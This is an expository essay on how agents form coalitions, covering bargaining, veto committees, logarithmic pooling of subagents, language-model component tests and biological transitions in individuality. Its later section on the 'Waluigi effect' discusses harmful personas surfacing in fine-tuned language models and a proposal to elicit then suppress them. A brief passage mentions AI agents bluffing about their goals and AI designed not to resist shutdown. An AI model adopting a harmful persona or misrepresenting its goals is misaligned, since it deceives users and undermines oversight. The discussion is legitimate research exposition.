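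The Nash bargaining solution, a rule from game theory, shows what giving up independence would involve. It multiplies the members' expected gains instead of adding them. If a cake is worth 1 to the person who gets it, giving it to Alice scores 1 × 0 = 0, and so does giving it to Bob. Tossing a fair coin for it scores ½ × ½ = ¼, so the toss ranks above giving the cake to either of them outright.

But once the coin has come up for Alice, giving her the cake scores 0 again, and another toss would score ¼. A group that reapplied the rule after every toss would never stop tossing. To avoid this, the group has to score the whole plan before the toss and then keep to it, which is why Garrabrant's point about earlier agreements matters. People who accept independence can reasonably treat the need for such a commitment as an argument against rejecting it.

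One reader replied that Ngo had misjudged what Alice and Bob would accept. If Alice values every slice equally, she should accept a gamble that gives her slightly more than twice as much cake half the time and nothing otherwise. Suppose they have $60, and a cake costs $10 to supply to one of them and $15 to the other, with each equally likely to be the cheaper one. If they split the money, each gets three cakes or two, an average of 2.5. If they spend it all on whoever is cheaper to supply, each gets six cakes or none, an average of 3. Both should agree in advance to the second plan, which is also what a merged agent with equal weights would choose. If they instead valued each extra slice less than the one before, as people usually do, maximizing a weighted sum of their utilities would normally mean dividing the cake between them.

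Another reader argued from the Pareto frontier, the set of outcomes in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. If Alice and Bob could both do better with a different merger, they would choose it, so they should end up on the frontier. Every point on the frontier maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities, at least if they can use lotteries. Where the frontier curves outward, the point they want is the best one for some choice of weights, so they can build an agent with those weights. Where it is straight, as in the cake example, they may need to toss a coin to decide which agent to build. In both cases, the result is an expected utility maximizer.

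Ngo largely accepted these points for idealized bargaining, but he thinks the approach fails once the bargaining is even slightly less than ideal. Alice and Bob each have a reason to lie about how hard it is to supply them with cake. Whichever of them learns that they will get no more cake has a reason to break the deal. An outsider, such as a friend of Alice's, could also exploit the deal by offering the pair cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, which would divert Bob's money to feeding her.

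Ngo gave marriage as another example. If each spouse makes some decisions without consulting the other, their choices will sometimes clash, and both could have done better. They could avoid this by making one spouse a dictator who takes the other's wishes into account. But few people would trust a spouse to keep doing so if nothing required it, so each keeps some power and they accept the inefficiency. Ngo thinks countries accept the inefficiency of democracy for the same reason.

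Some of the readers were thinking of AI systems, which might be able to prove what they want. One proposal was for two systems to jointly supervise building a replacement for one of them, so that both could see what program it runs. Ngo answered that this helps only if the goals are written explicitly in the program, which they aren't in a neural network. The proposal could also reward bluffing, since an agent might claim to get very angry without cake and then rebuild itself to make the claim true. He agreed that simple, visible goals make merging easier. Companies can merge partly because they roughly aim at shareholder value, and royal marriages could unite Spain because the rulers' interests stood in for those of their countries.

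The argument from the Pareto frontier seems right for agents that know each other's utilities and can enforce a deal. Most real groups lack these advantages, and the argument doesn't show how they could reach the frontier.

### Committees with a veto

We could keep the utility functions of a group's members separate instead of giving the group a single one. *Why Subagents?* (John Wentworth, 2019) does this with a committee that changes its pizza only if no member objects. One member cares only about getting pepperoni, and the other only about getting mushrooms.

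| Pizza | Pepperoni lover | Mushroom lover |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The committee will trade a plain pizza for any of the others, and a pizza with one topping for a pizza with both. It won't trade pepperoni for mushroom or mushroom for pepperoni, because one member always vetoes the change. Its preferences are incomplete, meaning that for some pairs of options it neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them. If it were indifferent between pepperoni and mushroom, it would be willing to swap either for the other, and would do so for a small payment.

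A common argument for expected utility is that anything else lets a trader take your money. If you prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, someone can lead you round in a circle, charging you for each trade. This can't happen to the committee, because it never makes a trade that leaves a member worse off. Wentworth shows that, with finitely many options, any preferences without such circles are the preferences of some committee with vetoes. The smallest number of members such a committee needs is called the order dimension of the preferences, which is two for the pizza committee.

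Incomplete preferences also help to describe agents whose choices depend on their past. Wentworth imagines a traveler who prefers New York to Boston when coming from Washington, but Boston to New York when coming from Philadelphia. These preferences are consistent if we treat "New York, coming from Washington" and "New York, coming from Philadelphia" as two different states. The traveler can't swap one for the other, so doesn't need a preference between them.

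Financial markets are Wentworth's main example. Traders never spontaneously redistribute their wealth, so a market has no preference between two distributions of wealth. The distribution it reaches depends on earlier trades and affects what the market does next, even if prices are the same. Wentworth suggested that humans may also behave roughly like committees of this kind, and he left the case of uncertainty as an open problem.

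The result describes an agent's choices but doesn't show that the agent has members. Someone might refuse to swap pepperoni for mushroom out of habit, or because comparing them is too much trouble. A commenter on *Why Subagents?* pointed out that many committees can have the same preferences. We could replace the two pizza lovers with members who agree that a pizza with both toppings is best and a plain one is worst, but disagree about which single topping is better. The new committee would accept and reject the same trades. Cartesian frames had a similar problem, since they allowed many ways to split a team's options and gave no reason to prefer one.

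The commenter asked how a committee of committees would behave. If every committee works by veto, a trade goes through only if no individual at any level objects, so the whole structure acts like one large committee. In *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, Danan, Gajdos and Tallon extend Harsanyi's theorem to such cases by representing both the group and each member by a set of utility functions instead of one. If the group is indifferent whenever all its members are, its preferences come from a set of weighted sums of the members' utility functions. The group and its members are then the same type of object, as Kulveit wanted, at least in their preferences.

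### Should the committee give up its vetoes?

Four years later, the AI researcher Nate Soares persuaded Wentworth in a debate that he had been wrong to think such committees waste nothing. Soares retells the debate in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* (2023). *Why Not Subagents?* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2023) sets out the new argument with a different pair of pizza eaters, John and David.

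| Pizza | Utility for John | Utility for David |
|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But if they have mushroom and someone offers anchovy, John vetoes the trade. If they have anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, David vetoes it. They can therefore miss a chance to get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. No utility function for the pair fits these choices. If "no preference" meant equal utility, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so mushroom would equal pepperoni, even though both prefer pepperoni.

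So John and David sign a contract. John gives up his veto on trading mushroom for anchovy, and David gives up his on trading anchovy for pepperoni. The pair now ranks all five pizzas: sausage, pepperoni, anchovy, mushroom, cheese.

Whether both gain depends on how often each offer comes up. Suppose that over 100 evenings they expect to be offered anchovy in place of mushroom on 20, and pepperoni in place of anchovy on 60. Under the contract, David gains 2 on each of the 20 and loses 1 on each of the 60, a net loss of 20, so he won't sign. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by adding a random draw when the two sign. If the draw binds David with probability one third, the expected number of evenings on which he gives up anchovy falls from 60 to 20. The expected number of anchovy pizzas is then the same as without the contract, and on average 20 mushroom pizzas become pepperoni. Each person expects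 to gain 20.

Wentworth and Lorell argue that a pair like this has an incentive to keep making contracts until its preferences are those of a utility maximizer. They present the argument as a sketch and list several gaps, including the assumptions that John and David expect the same offers and that they think ahead when they sign the contract but not when they trade. They also challenge economists who hold that real markets have no single utility function. If that is true, someone could get rich by arranging contracts that capture the unclaimed gains in those markets.

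The contract also shares a weakness with the coin toss over the cake, because after the draw either David or John will always wish he hadn't signed. If the draw binds David, he can expect to lose 20 overall, and if it doesn't, John can expect to lose 20. Even before the draw, people who hide what they want can fail to agree on a deal that would benefit them both, as economists have long known.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley objected that the problem is how the pair trades, not its incomplete preferences. An agent that looks ahead can see that accepting anchovy may lead to pepperoni, so it can reject any plan that is worse than another available plan and choose freely among the rest. An agent that doesn't look ahead will sometimes miss the pepperoni, but it won't know what it has missed, so it has no reason to change its preferences. This leaves open the case where a designer, or evolution,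 looks ahead for an agent that can't. Thornley has a practical interest in the question because he has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down.

In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) proves a version of Thornley's claim. Under Petersen's rule, an agent chooses any acceptable plan that no other available plan has beaten at an earlier stage. If its preferences and planning meet certain conditions, an agent that follows this rule never takes a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

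Petersen distinguishes what an agent happened to choose from what it was free to choose, and argues that we confuse the two if we say an agent like this might act as if its preferences were complete after enough choices. A mule that can't compare hay with water may walk toward the hay, and we can then predict where it will end up, but it could equally well have gone to the water. Petersen also proves limits on how complete an agent's preferences can become when it doesn't know what choices are coming. If no new options appear, its preferences don't become any more complete.

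These theorems are about a single agent, though, and John and David are two separate agents. Suppose they have mushroom and know they will be offered anchovy and then pepperoni. John would accept anchovy as a step toward pepperoni. But once they have anchovy, David prefers to keep it and will veto the pepperoni. John can foresee this, so he vetoes the anchovy, and they are left with mushroom. A single agent could avoid this by following Petersen's rule, but John and David can avoid it only if David promises not to veto the pepperoni and John can trust him. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument still applies to real committees, as long as something makes their members keep their contracts.

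### Markets, auctions and votes

Ngo wants to design groups whose members have no reason to cheat. When one person cuts a cake and another chooses the first piece, the cutter does best by cutting it evenly, and neither has to be honest or trust the other. Such a procedure is called incentive-compatible because each participant does best by following it. In an ordinary bargain, the parties agree on what to do, so a complete bargain would have to cover every situation that might arise. Ngo proposes that they bargain over procedures instead, since a procedure can also handle situations nobody foresaw.

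But a procedure, unlike an agent, has no beliefs or goals of its own. Kulveit made the same complaint about voting theory. In 2025 Ngo sketched a way to supply beliefs and goals, which he calls coalitional agency. He started from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent constantly predicts what it will sense and acts to make some of those predictions come true. In Ngo's version, the predictions come from competing subagents, and each part of the agent's thinking needs a suitable procedure.

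For beliefs, he proposes a prediction market. Suppose a share pays $1 if it rains and currently costs 50 cents. A subagent that thinks rain has probability 0.7 will buy, which pushes the price up. The final price serves as the whole agent's probability of rain. Subagents that predict well get richer and gain influence. They can also profit from inconsistencies between prices, and their trades tend to remove those inconsistencies.

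Using probabilities also avoids the judges' dilemma. If each judge's "yes" counts as probability 1 and each "no" as 0, the averages are 2/3 for the contract, 2/3 for the breach and 1/3 for liability. These are perfectly consistent. The contradiction appeared only because the court had to turn each number into a yes or no. List and Pettit deliberately set degrees of belief aside, so this doesn't conflict with their theorem, but a court has to reach a verdict eventually. (Averaging is also not the only way to combine probabilities. A logarithmic pool, for instance, multiplies them.)

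A market is less suitable for choosing actions. Traders can profit by predicting any one step of a complicated plan, but the plan only succeeds if every step goes right. Ngo therefore suggests an auction, in which subagents bid for the right to carry out a plan and the winner receives the resulting reward. If subagents bid no more than the reward they expect, those that are overconfident about their plans will lose money. A reader pointed out that a subagent might still overbid to mislead its rivals, if that would benefit it later.

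Values can't be tested against events as predictions can, so Ngo proposes that subagents vote on them. He favors random ballot, in which an option's chance of being chosen equals its share of the votes. This encourages compromise. Suppose two subagents have half the votes each, and each has a favorite option worth 1 to itself and nothing to the other. If both vote for their favorites, each has an expected value of 0.5. If a compromise is worth 0.7 to each, both gain by switching to it together. Repeated deals like this could build small coalitions into larger ones. Ngo admits that random ballot also rewards subagents for starting with extreme demands, because others will then offer more to get them to back down.

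Random ballot is essentially the random-dictator rule from Jørgensen and colleagues' pollution study, where treating a country as a single agent made the predictions worse. Treating a coalition as a single agent would cause the same problem if the coalition actually chose its values at random. A coalition whose members had all settled on a compromise would be much easier to describe as having a goal. Ngo suggests treating the whole distribution of votes as the coalition's goal and judging a plan by how closely its results match that distribution.

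Ngo's central hypothesis is that expected utility maximizers who bargained over procedures under ideal conditions would often arrive at something like this combination of markets, auctions and votes. He calls the work vague and tentative. The best mathematical support he cites is *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, which considers two people with different beliefs who share one machine. Critch proves that if the machine keeps them on the Pareto frontier, the weight it gives each person must grow or shrink over time according to how well that person predicted the machine's observations.

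Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 0.8, Bob thinks it is 0.4, and they start with equal weights. If it rains, Alice's weight is twice Bob's, so the machine gives her the cake. If it stays dry, Bob's weight is three times hers, so he gets the cake. Alice thinks she has an 80% chance of getting it, and Bob thinks he has a 60% chance, so both prefer this to a coin toss. When two people have the same beliefs, the weights never change. *Servant of Many Masters* (2017), a follow-up paper, derives Harsanyi's weighted sum from this special case.

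The shifting weights look like the winnings of traders in a prediction market, which is why Ngo thinks bargaining would lead to one. But Critch's theorem doesn't cover auctions or votes. It also takes Alice's and Bob's utilities and beliefs as given, so it doesn't address the lying that led Ngo to look for new procedures.

The replies to Ngo since 2025 have mostly questioned whether capable agents need to be coalitions. One critic pointed out that a chess program can search moves and score positions without containing anything like a subagent. The critic also argued that a coalition that works well enough stops looking like a coalition. A Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of small organisms with different jobs, but is easily mistaken for a single jellyfish. On this view, strong pressure to perform well turns subagents into components that serve one goal.

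Ngo replied that the two pictures agree only for an agent that plans almost perfectly. The chess program Stockfish can ignore every rule of thumb because it has calculated so many lines of play. An agent that can't plan this well in the real world needs a part that can object to a clever plan, even if that part can't say exactly what is wrong with it. Ngo also accepted that the division into subagents stops somewhere. He would stop at something like a subagent for picking up a cup, which scores 1 if it succeeds within a second, 0 if it fails and −10 if it knocks the cup over.

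The critic later doubted that the standard theory of probabilistic belief is a complete account of intelligence, but still wasn't convinced that coalitions are the right replacement.

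## Do the parts gain by forming a whole?

In Ngo's coalitional agency, subagents use a market to settle their beliefs and a vote to settle their values. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) represents both with one probability distribution. This makes it possible to ask whether each member of a group does better, by its own standard, than it would alone.

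In their model, an agent is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. As in active inference, these probabilities express the agent's goals as well as its predictions. For example, an agent that likes cats gives a high probability to seeing itself stroke one. The agent acts by drawing an outcome at random according to these probabilities.

The same probabilities measure how much the agent likes each outcome. If agent *i* gives outcome *o* the probability *P*ᵢ(*o*), its utility for that outcome is the natural logarithm of that probability, log *P*ᵢ(*o*). An outcome the agent is certain of has a utility of 0, and as the probability approaches zero, the utility falls without limit. Forecasters call this the logarithmic score and use it to grade predictions.

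### A weekend for two

Suppose Clara and Dan each spend weekends at home, in the mountains or at the beach. Both usually stay at home. When they don't, Clara almost always goes to the mountains and Dan to the beach. There are two standard ways to combine their probability distributions into one for the couple.

| | Mountains | Beach | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clara | 0.4 | 0.0001 | 0.5999 |
| Dan | 0.0001 | 0.4 | 0.5999 |
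| Linear pool | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The linear pool is a weighted average:

*P*(*o*) = *β*₁*P*₁(*o*) + … + *β*ₙ*P*ₙ(*o*).

The logarithmic pool raises each member's probability to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

*P*(*o*) = *P*₁(*o*)^*β*₁ × … × *P*ₙ(*o*)^*β*ₙ / *Z*.

The weights *β* add up to one, and *Z* is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one as well. Clara and Dan have equal weights, so their logarithmic pool uses the square root of the product of their probabilities. This is √(0.4 × 0.0001), or about 0.006, for the mountains and 0.5999 for staying at home. Dividing each value by the total for all the options, about 0.613, gives the last row of the table.

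Alone, Clara has an average utility of about −0.674. In the linear pool it drops to −2.33, and in the logarithmic pool it rises to −0.605. Dan's figures are the same. Lee and colleagues call the change the welfare gap:

Δᵢ = E_P[log *P*ᵢ] − E_Pᵢ[log *P*ᵢ].

The first term is agent *i*'s average utility when outcomes follow the group's distribution, and the second is its average utility when outcomes follow the agent's own distribution. The difference is about −1.66 for the linear pool and +0.07 for the logarithmic pool.

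The linear pool is the random-dictator rule again, where a coin toss picks the dictator each weekend. So the couple spends a fifth of its weekends at the beach, where Clara's utility is about −9.2. In the logarithmic pool, each of them comes close to vetoing the trip that only the other likes. Neither objects to staying at home, so they do that almost every weekend. Clara loses her mountain trips too, but staying at home was already her most likely outcome and so had the highest utility for her.

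Pooling benefits them only if each has a near-total veto over the other's trip. If each gave the other's trip a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.0001, and home 0.59, the logarithmic pool would still send them to the beach on 9% of weekends, and it would lower each from about −0.72 to −0.92.

The logarithmic pool also follows from averaging utilities, if we treat each member's log probabilities as its utilities. Taking their weighted average and converting the result back into a distribution gives exactly this pool. The average is a weighted sum of utilities, as in Harsanyi's theorem, but the group draws its outcome at random from the distribution instead of always picking the one with the highest utility.

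### When everyone can gain

Lee and colleagues rewrite the welfare gap as

Δᵢ = H(*P*ᵢ) − H(*P*) − KL(*P*‖*P*ᵢ).

H is entropy, a measure of how uncertain a distribution is, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly *P*ᵢ predicts outcomes that follow *P*. KL is never negative, so a member gains only if the group's entropy is lower than the member's own by more than the KL between them. For Clara in the logarithmic pool, entropy falls from 0.674 to 0.115. She gains because this drop of 0.559 is larger than the KL of 0.490.

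This explains why a linear pool can never benefit everyone. The average of different distributions is always more uncertain than its members are on average. The weighted average of the gaps is therefore negative, so at least one member must lose.

With only two outcomes, the logarithmic pool fails too. Suppose the couple can only go out or stay in, and let *x* be the probability of staying in. The gap simplifies to

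Δᵢ = (*x* − *x*ᵢ) log(*x*ᵢ / (1 − *x*ᵢ)),

so a member gains only if the group makes that member's likelier outcome likelier still. But the pool always lies between its members. If Clara gives staying in 0.6 and Dan gives it 0.9, the pool gives it about 0.79. Clara gains and Dan loses. If they leaned in opposite directions, both would lose.

A third outcome makes a compromise possible. The general construction in Lee and colleagues' proof resembles the weekend example. All the members share a very likely default, and each gives a small probability to one private alternative and far smaller probabilities to the others' alternatives. If these probabilities are small enough, every member gains under any weighting that doesn't give one member all the weight.

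In some groups, no choice of weights lets every member gain. For example, suppose three friends are choosing a film, and each gives a different film 90% probability and splits the rest equally between the other two. A friend's average utility depends only on how often the group picks that friend's film, so each friend gains only if the group picks their film more than 90% of the time. This can be true for at most one of them. Filling a group with near-copies of itself doesn't generally solve the problem. If the members differ only slightly from the whole, their weighted gains and losses cancel to a first approximation, so they can't all gain, except possibly in the special case where each of these first-order effects is zero.

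### Is expecting the same as wanting?

By the formula, Clara would be happiest if she stayed at home every weekend, which would give her an average of −0.511. But when she is free to choose, she goes to the mountains 40% of the time. Either she is bad at getting what she wants, or the frequencies of her trips don't measure how much she wants them. She may like variety, which the model can't represent because it treats whatever an agent does most often as what it would always like to do.

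In forecasting, the logarithmic score encourages people to report the true probabilities, because doing so gives them the best expected score. The welfare gap instead holds an agent's probabilities fixed and changes the distribution of outcomes, so the expected score rises when outcomes become easier for the agent to predict. Someone who gives rain a probability of 0.6 and joins someone who gives it 0.77 ends up in a group that gives it 0.69. This counts as a gain for the first person, even if they dislike rain.

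Lee and colleagues begin with a more general definition, in which an agent's welfare can be any function of the outcome, and the impossibility for two outcomes disappears. Suppose one person is almost certain of rain but wants sun, and another is almost certain of sun but wants rain. Pooling their beliefs with equal weights gives rain and sun a probability of one half each. Each person's preferred weather is now more probable than that person had thought, so both have gained by the definition. The weather hasn't changed, so it is hard to see this as a benefit unless the distributions also control what happens. The result about two outcomes therefore depends on equating probability with preference, and isn't a general fact about groups.

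The case for logarithmic pooling is also better for beliefs than for wants. The philosophers Pettigrew and Weisberg, in *Geometric Pooling*, which is another name for the same rule, consider two people who start with the same probabilities for two tosses of a coin. One sees the first toss land heads and the other sees the second land tails. The logarithmic pool of their new opinions is certain of heads followed by tails, which is what anyone who saw both tosses would conclude. The linear pool gives that sequence only a third, and spreads the rest over two sequences that one of them has already ruled out. (As Pettigrew and Weisberg point out, some other rules also get this right, and the two could more easily have told each other what they saw.)

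A near-veto makes sense here because someone who gives an outcome no chance may have seen evidence against it. Dan's dislike of the mountains isn't evidence, but the pool gives it the same power. *Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* (2026), which uses logarithmic pooling for preferences, distinguishes the two cases. We can ask whether agents who pool beliefs converge on the truth, and how quickly. Pooled preferences have no truth to converge on, so we ask instead how the rule resolves conflicts between the agents and how much weight it gives each of them.

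The geometric pool also depends on how finely we divide up the possible outcomes, as Pettigrew and Weisberg note. If we count the mountains and the beach as a single outcome, "going away", then Clara and Dan have identical distributions, with 0.4001 for going away and 0.5999 for staying at home. Their pool is that same distribution, so nobody gains or loses. If we list the two trips separately, the couple stays at home 98% of the time instead of 60%. The linear pool gives 60% either way. This is awkward for a theory meant to work at every scale, because a coarser description of the outcomes changes both what the group does and whether its members benefit.

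The model also assumes that the members have the same list of outcomes. This suits language models, which all choose from a fixed vocabulary, better than it suits a firm and its accountant. Pettigrew (2022), in *Aggregating agents with opinions about different propositions*, notes that there are far fewer proposals for pooling when members have opinions about different things, and argues that four of them don't work.

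### Dividing one agent into many

Lee and colleagues also work in the other direction, starting from a whole and looking for its parts. They prove that any agent that gives every outcome some probability is the logarithmic pool of as many different subagents as we like, and their proof shows how to construct them. To split an agent *P* into two parts with equal weights, we can choose almost any distribution *Q* as the first part. The second part is then proportional to *P*²/*Q*, which compensates for the differences between *Q* and *P*.

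Take a person who spends free evenings eating, sleeping or playing. Here are two of the endless ways to split them in half.

| | Eat | Sleep | Play |
|---|---|---|---|
| The person | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Split 1, playful part | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Split 1, other part | 0.725 | 0.261 | 0.014 |
| Split 2, hungry part | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Split 2, other part | 0.194 | 0.558 | 0.248 |

Both splits pool to the same person. We could also have started with a part that wants to sleep 99% of the time. Lee and colleagues prove that we can fix several parts in advance and further parts will always exist that complete the agent. They present this as a strength, since people do seem to have an unlimited number of overlapping desires. But it also means that we can't tell from an agent's distribution which parts it has. Taking logarithms turns the pool into a sum, so finding the parts is like trying to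 identify two numbers when we know only that they add up to ten.

Requiring every part to gain would exclude many splits, including the first one in the table, where the playful part does much worse than it would alone. But if one split meets this requirement, others do too, because we can shift a little probability in one part and offset the change in another. The whole stays the same, and if the shift is small enough, every part still gains.

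Cartesian frames and committees with vetoes had the same problem. Dennett's test for real patterns suggests that we would also need the split to shorten the description. Describing the person's evenings takes two numbers, because the third probability follows from the others. Describing two parts and their relative weight takes five, so here the split makes the description longer. But suppose the person's probabilities differ on each of 100 evenings, and the same two parts account for all of them, with only the weights changing. Then 104 numbers replace 200, and we have some reason to call the parts real. We would have another reason if an intervention removed one part and left the other's behavior in place.

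Sometimes we don't need a theorem to show that a system has parts, because someone built the parts separately. *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026) combines language models that each represent a different concept. It divides each model's distribution by that of a common background model, multiplies the results together, and then multiplies by the background distribution once, so that what the models share isn't counted several times.

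The theory handles nested groups more neatly. If we replace Clara with two subagents that pool to Clara and split her weight between them, the couple's distribution doesn't change. This gives Kulveit the single type of object he wanted at every level. However, an agent can benefit from joining a group while one of its own parts loses. Suppose Clara consists of two equally weighted parts, an outdoor part that gives the mountains probability 0.9 and home 0.0999, and a homebody whose probabilities are set so that the two pool to Clara. Clara gains by joining Dan, but the outdoor part's average utility falls from −0.33 to −2.35, while the homebody's barely changes, from −0.190 to −0.188.

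Lee and colleagues prove that in any group where everyone gains, there is a way to split a member that leaves one of its parts worse off. This is less alarming than it sounds, because we choose how to split the members. But it does mean that whether everyone gains depends on who we count as a member.

### Testing the gap on language models

Lee and colleagues are thinking of neural networks. A language model picks its next word, or piece of a word, by computing a score for each candidate and converting the scores into probabilities. If several parts of the network each add to the scores, the model's distribution is a logarithmic pool of the parts' distributions. We can measure whether those parts benefit from being pooled.

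Ren, Lee and Kondor, in *When Do Transformer Components Compose?*, did so for three trained models, Llama 3.1 8B, Pythia 1.4B and Gemma 2 2B. They sorted each model's components into groups, either at random or with a genetic algorithm, which searches by altering and recombining its best attempts. They counted a grouping as feasible if no group in it had a negative gap. Random groupings were often feasible in Llama, rarely in Pythia and never in Gemma. The genetic algorithm found a feasible grouping in all but one of the trained cases.

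When Ren and colleagues scrambled the models' parameters, feasible groupings became much harder to find by either method. The gap therefore depends on something the models acquired in training, not just on the formula. But the large differences between models show how much the results depend on architecture and the grouping method, and a search for feasible groupings will tend to find them. Ren and colleagues leave open whether the gap reflects subagents or only some broader coherence among the parts.

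### Luigi and Waluigi

Some users of language models have noticed that training a model to be helpful can make it easier to draw out the opposite behavior, for example through role-play. They call this the Waluigi effect, after the villainous counterpart of the video-game character Luigi. Lee and colleagues offer an explanation in terms of weights.

Suppose a model pools three personas, and its replies are either kind or rude. Luigi is kind 80% of the time, Waluigi 20%, and a neutral persona 50%. With weights of 0.5 for Luigi, 0.1 for Waluigi and 0.4 for the neutral persona, the model is kind about 64% of the time. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.6 and the model's behavior stays exactly the same, Waluigi's weight must rise to 0.2 and the neutral persona's must fall to 0.2.

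The theorem applies when the model's behavior changes less than Luigi's extra weight alone would change it, including when it doesn't change at all. To offset the extra weight, either personas opposed to Luigi must gain weight or personas that resemble Luigi must lose it. Lee and colleagues justify this limit on behavior change partly by noting that developers often penalize a model for moving far from its original behavior during fine-tuning, to preserve its abilities.

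They also describe a case in which Waluigi's weight has to rise because Waluigi is the only opposed persona and none of the others loses weight. This is impossible as stated, since the weights add up to one, and if Luigi and Waluigi both gain, another persona must lose. Waluigi's weight does have to rise if the added weight comes from a persona that is neutral between them, as in the example above, but only if behavior barely changes. If developers let the model become kinder, Luigi can take weight from the neutral persona or from Waluigi.

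A second theorem concerns the best way to make harmful outcomes less likely. Changing the weights of a model's existing personas moves its behavior only in certain directions, and there may be none that leads straight to less harm. Lee and colleagues propose first bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it. If Waluigi isn't just a mixture of existing personas, this adds a new direction. Someone who wants to go north-east but can only walk north will make more progress with each step once they can also walk east. Similarly, to a first approximation, the same small change in behavior can now reduce harm by more, provided the new direction affects the harm in question.

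However, the mathematics doesn't require the new persona to be harmful. A persona exactly opposite to Waluigi would add the same direction, and developers could give it more weight. Ordinary reinforcement does worse in the theorem because it is limited to the old personas. The comparison also leaves out the change in behavior needed to bring out Waluigi, which could be the most dangerous step for a deployed model.

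Lee and colleagues describe the analysis as a theoretical baseline. They say that "persona", "Luigi" and "Waluigi" are heuristic names for components of a probability model, which need not correspond to any circuit in a trained network or to anything a person could interpret. This caution is necessary because, by their theorem about free division, we can write almost any persona into a model's distribution and then solve for the rest, so finding a Waluigi in a decomposition isn't evidence that the model contains one.

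## How do cells and organisms become parts of a larger individual?

An animal's cells exist however we describe the animal, unlike the parts of a probability distribution, which we can divide in endless ways. The cells' ancestors lived alone for a very long time, so biologists can ask how things that once reproduced by themselves came to reproduce only as parts of something larger.

John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the question its modern form in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). Molecules that copied themselves came together in cells. One cell engulfed another, whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that supply most of our cells' energy. Cells formed plants and animals, and some insects formed colonies. After each change, units that had been able to replicate independently could do so only as part of a larger whole. For example, a liver cell still divides,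 but its descendants die with the body.

Forming a larger individual is difficult because natural selection also acts on its parts. A cell that divides faster than its neighbors leaves more copies of itself, even if this harms the body.

### Selection within groups and between them

George Price, a former Manhattan Project chemist who took up evolutionary theory, found an equation that separates the two kinds of selection. Suppose a population consists of groups of equal size. Each contains some cooperators, which help the other members at a cost to themselves, and some cheaters, which accept help and give none. Let *p* be the share of cooperators in a group and Δ*p* the change in that share over a generation. Let *w* be the number of offspring the group produces, divided by the average for all groups. The change in the share of cooperators in the whole population is then

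Δ*p̄* = Cov(*w*, *p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*).

The first term is the covariance between a group's productivity and its share of cooperators. It measures selection between groups and is positive if groups with more cooperators tend to have more offspring. The second term is the average change in the share of cooperators within groups, weighted by group productivity. In this example, it measures selection within groups.

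*Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) explains that the equation follows from definitions alone. Each group contributes to the next generation in proportion to *w*, so the new overall share is E(*w*(*p* + Δ*p*)). Subtracting the old share, E(*p*), leaves E(*wp*) − E(*p*) + E(*w*Δ*p*). Since *w* averages one, the first two terms equal the covariance of *w* and *p*.

*Acknowledging selection at sub-organismal levels resolves controversy on pro-cooperation mechanisms* (Shou, 2015) gives an example in which the two kinds of selection oppose each other. Each cooperator has one offspring and enables every other member of its group to have one more. Each cheater has two offspring and does not help the others.

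| | Cooperators at the start | Offspring | Cooperators among the offspring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 of 6 (17%) | 16 | 1 (6%) |
| Group 2 | 5 of 6 (83%) | 32 | 25 (78%) |
| Both | 6 of 12 (50%) | 48 | 26 (54%) |

The share of cooperators falls in both groups but rises overall because group 2 has twice as many offspring as group 1. Selection between groups adds 11.1 percentage points and selection within groups removes 6.9, for a net gain of 4.2.

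If both groups started with three cooperators, the covariance would be zero and the overall share of cooperators would fall to 37.5%. If one group had only cooperators and the other only cheaters, neither group's mix could change, and the overall share would rise to 75%. Cooperation spreads most easily when groups differ but members of the same group are alike.

The covariance can be positive even when the groups themselves have no effect on reproduction. Suppose blue cells always leave three offspring and red cells always leave one, whatever their neighbors are. A group with one blue cell out of six has 8 offspring, and a group with five has 16. The covariance is again 11.1 points, although no cell has affected any other. The philosopher Samir Okasha calls such cases cross-level by-products in *Evolution and the Levels of Selection* (2006). Similarly, the two strangers in the mall chose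 independently, but their choices also fitted a model with a single agent.

*The role of the ecological scaffold* explains that we can measure a group's success by averaging the success of its members or by counting the new groups it produces. For example, we measure a dog's reproductive success by counting its puppies, not the cells in them. Okasha argues that the first measure suits the early stages of a transition and the second suits the later ones, once groups have begun to reproduce as groups.

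The biologist Richard Michod describes the formation of a larger individual as a transfer of fitness from the parts to the whole. His best-known example is *Volvox*, a green alga that forms hollow spheres. One species has about 2,000 small cells that swim and never reproduce, and up to 16 large ones that reproduce and can't swim, so only the whole sphere does both.

Some biologists say that the fitness of the whole becomes "decoupled" from that of its cells. Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022) argue in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality* that this can't literally happen. A colony's descendants consist of its cells' descendants, so colonies and cells must multiply at the same rate if we measure both over the same period and the mix of colony sizes is stable. However, a tradeoff between traits can change. For example, a lineage may evolve a way to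 swim well without reproducing more slowly.

### Why the parts stop competing

Most animals start life as a single cell, so nearly all their cells carry the same genes. An animal therefore resembles the group that had only cooperators. If a mutation for cheating arises in an egg or sperm, every cell of the next body inherits it, and there are no cooperators to exploit.

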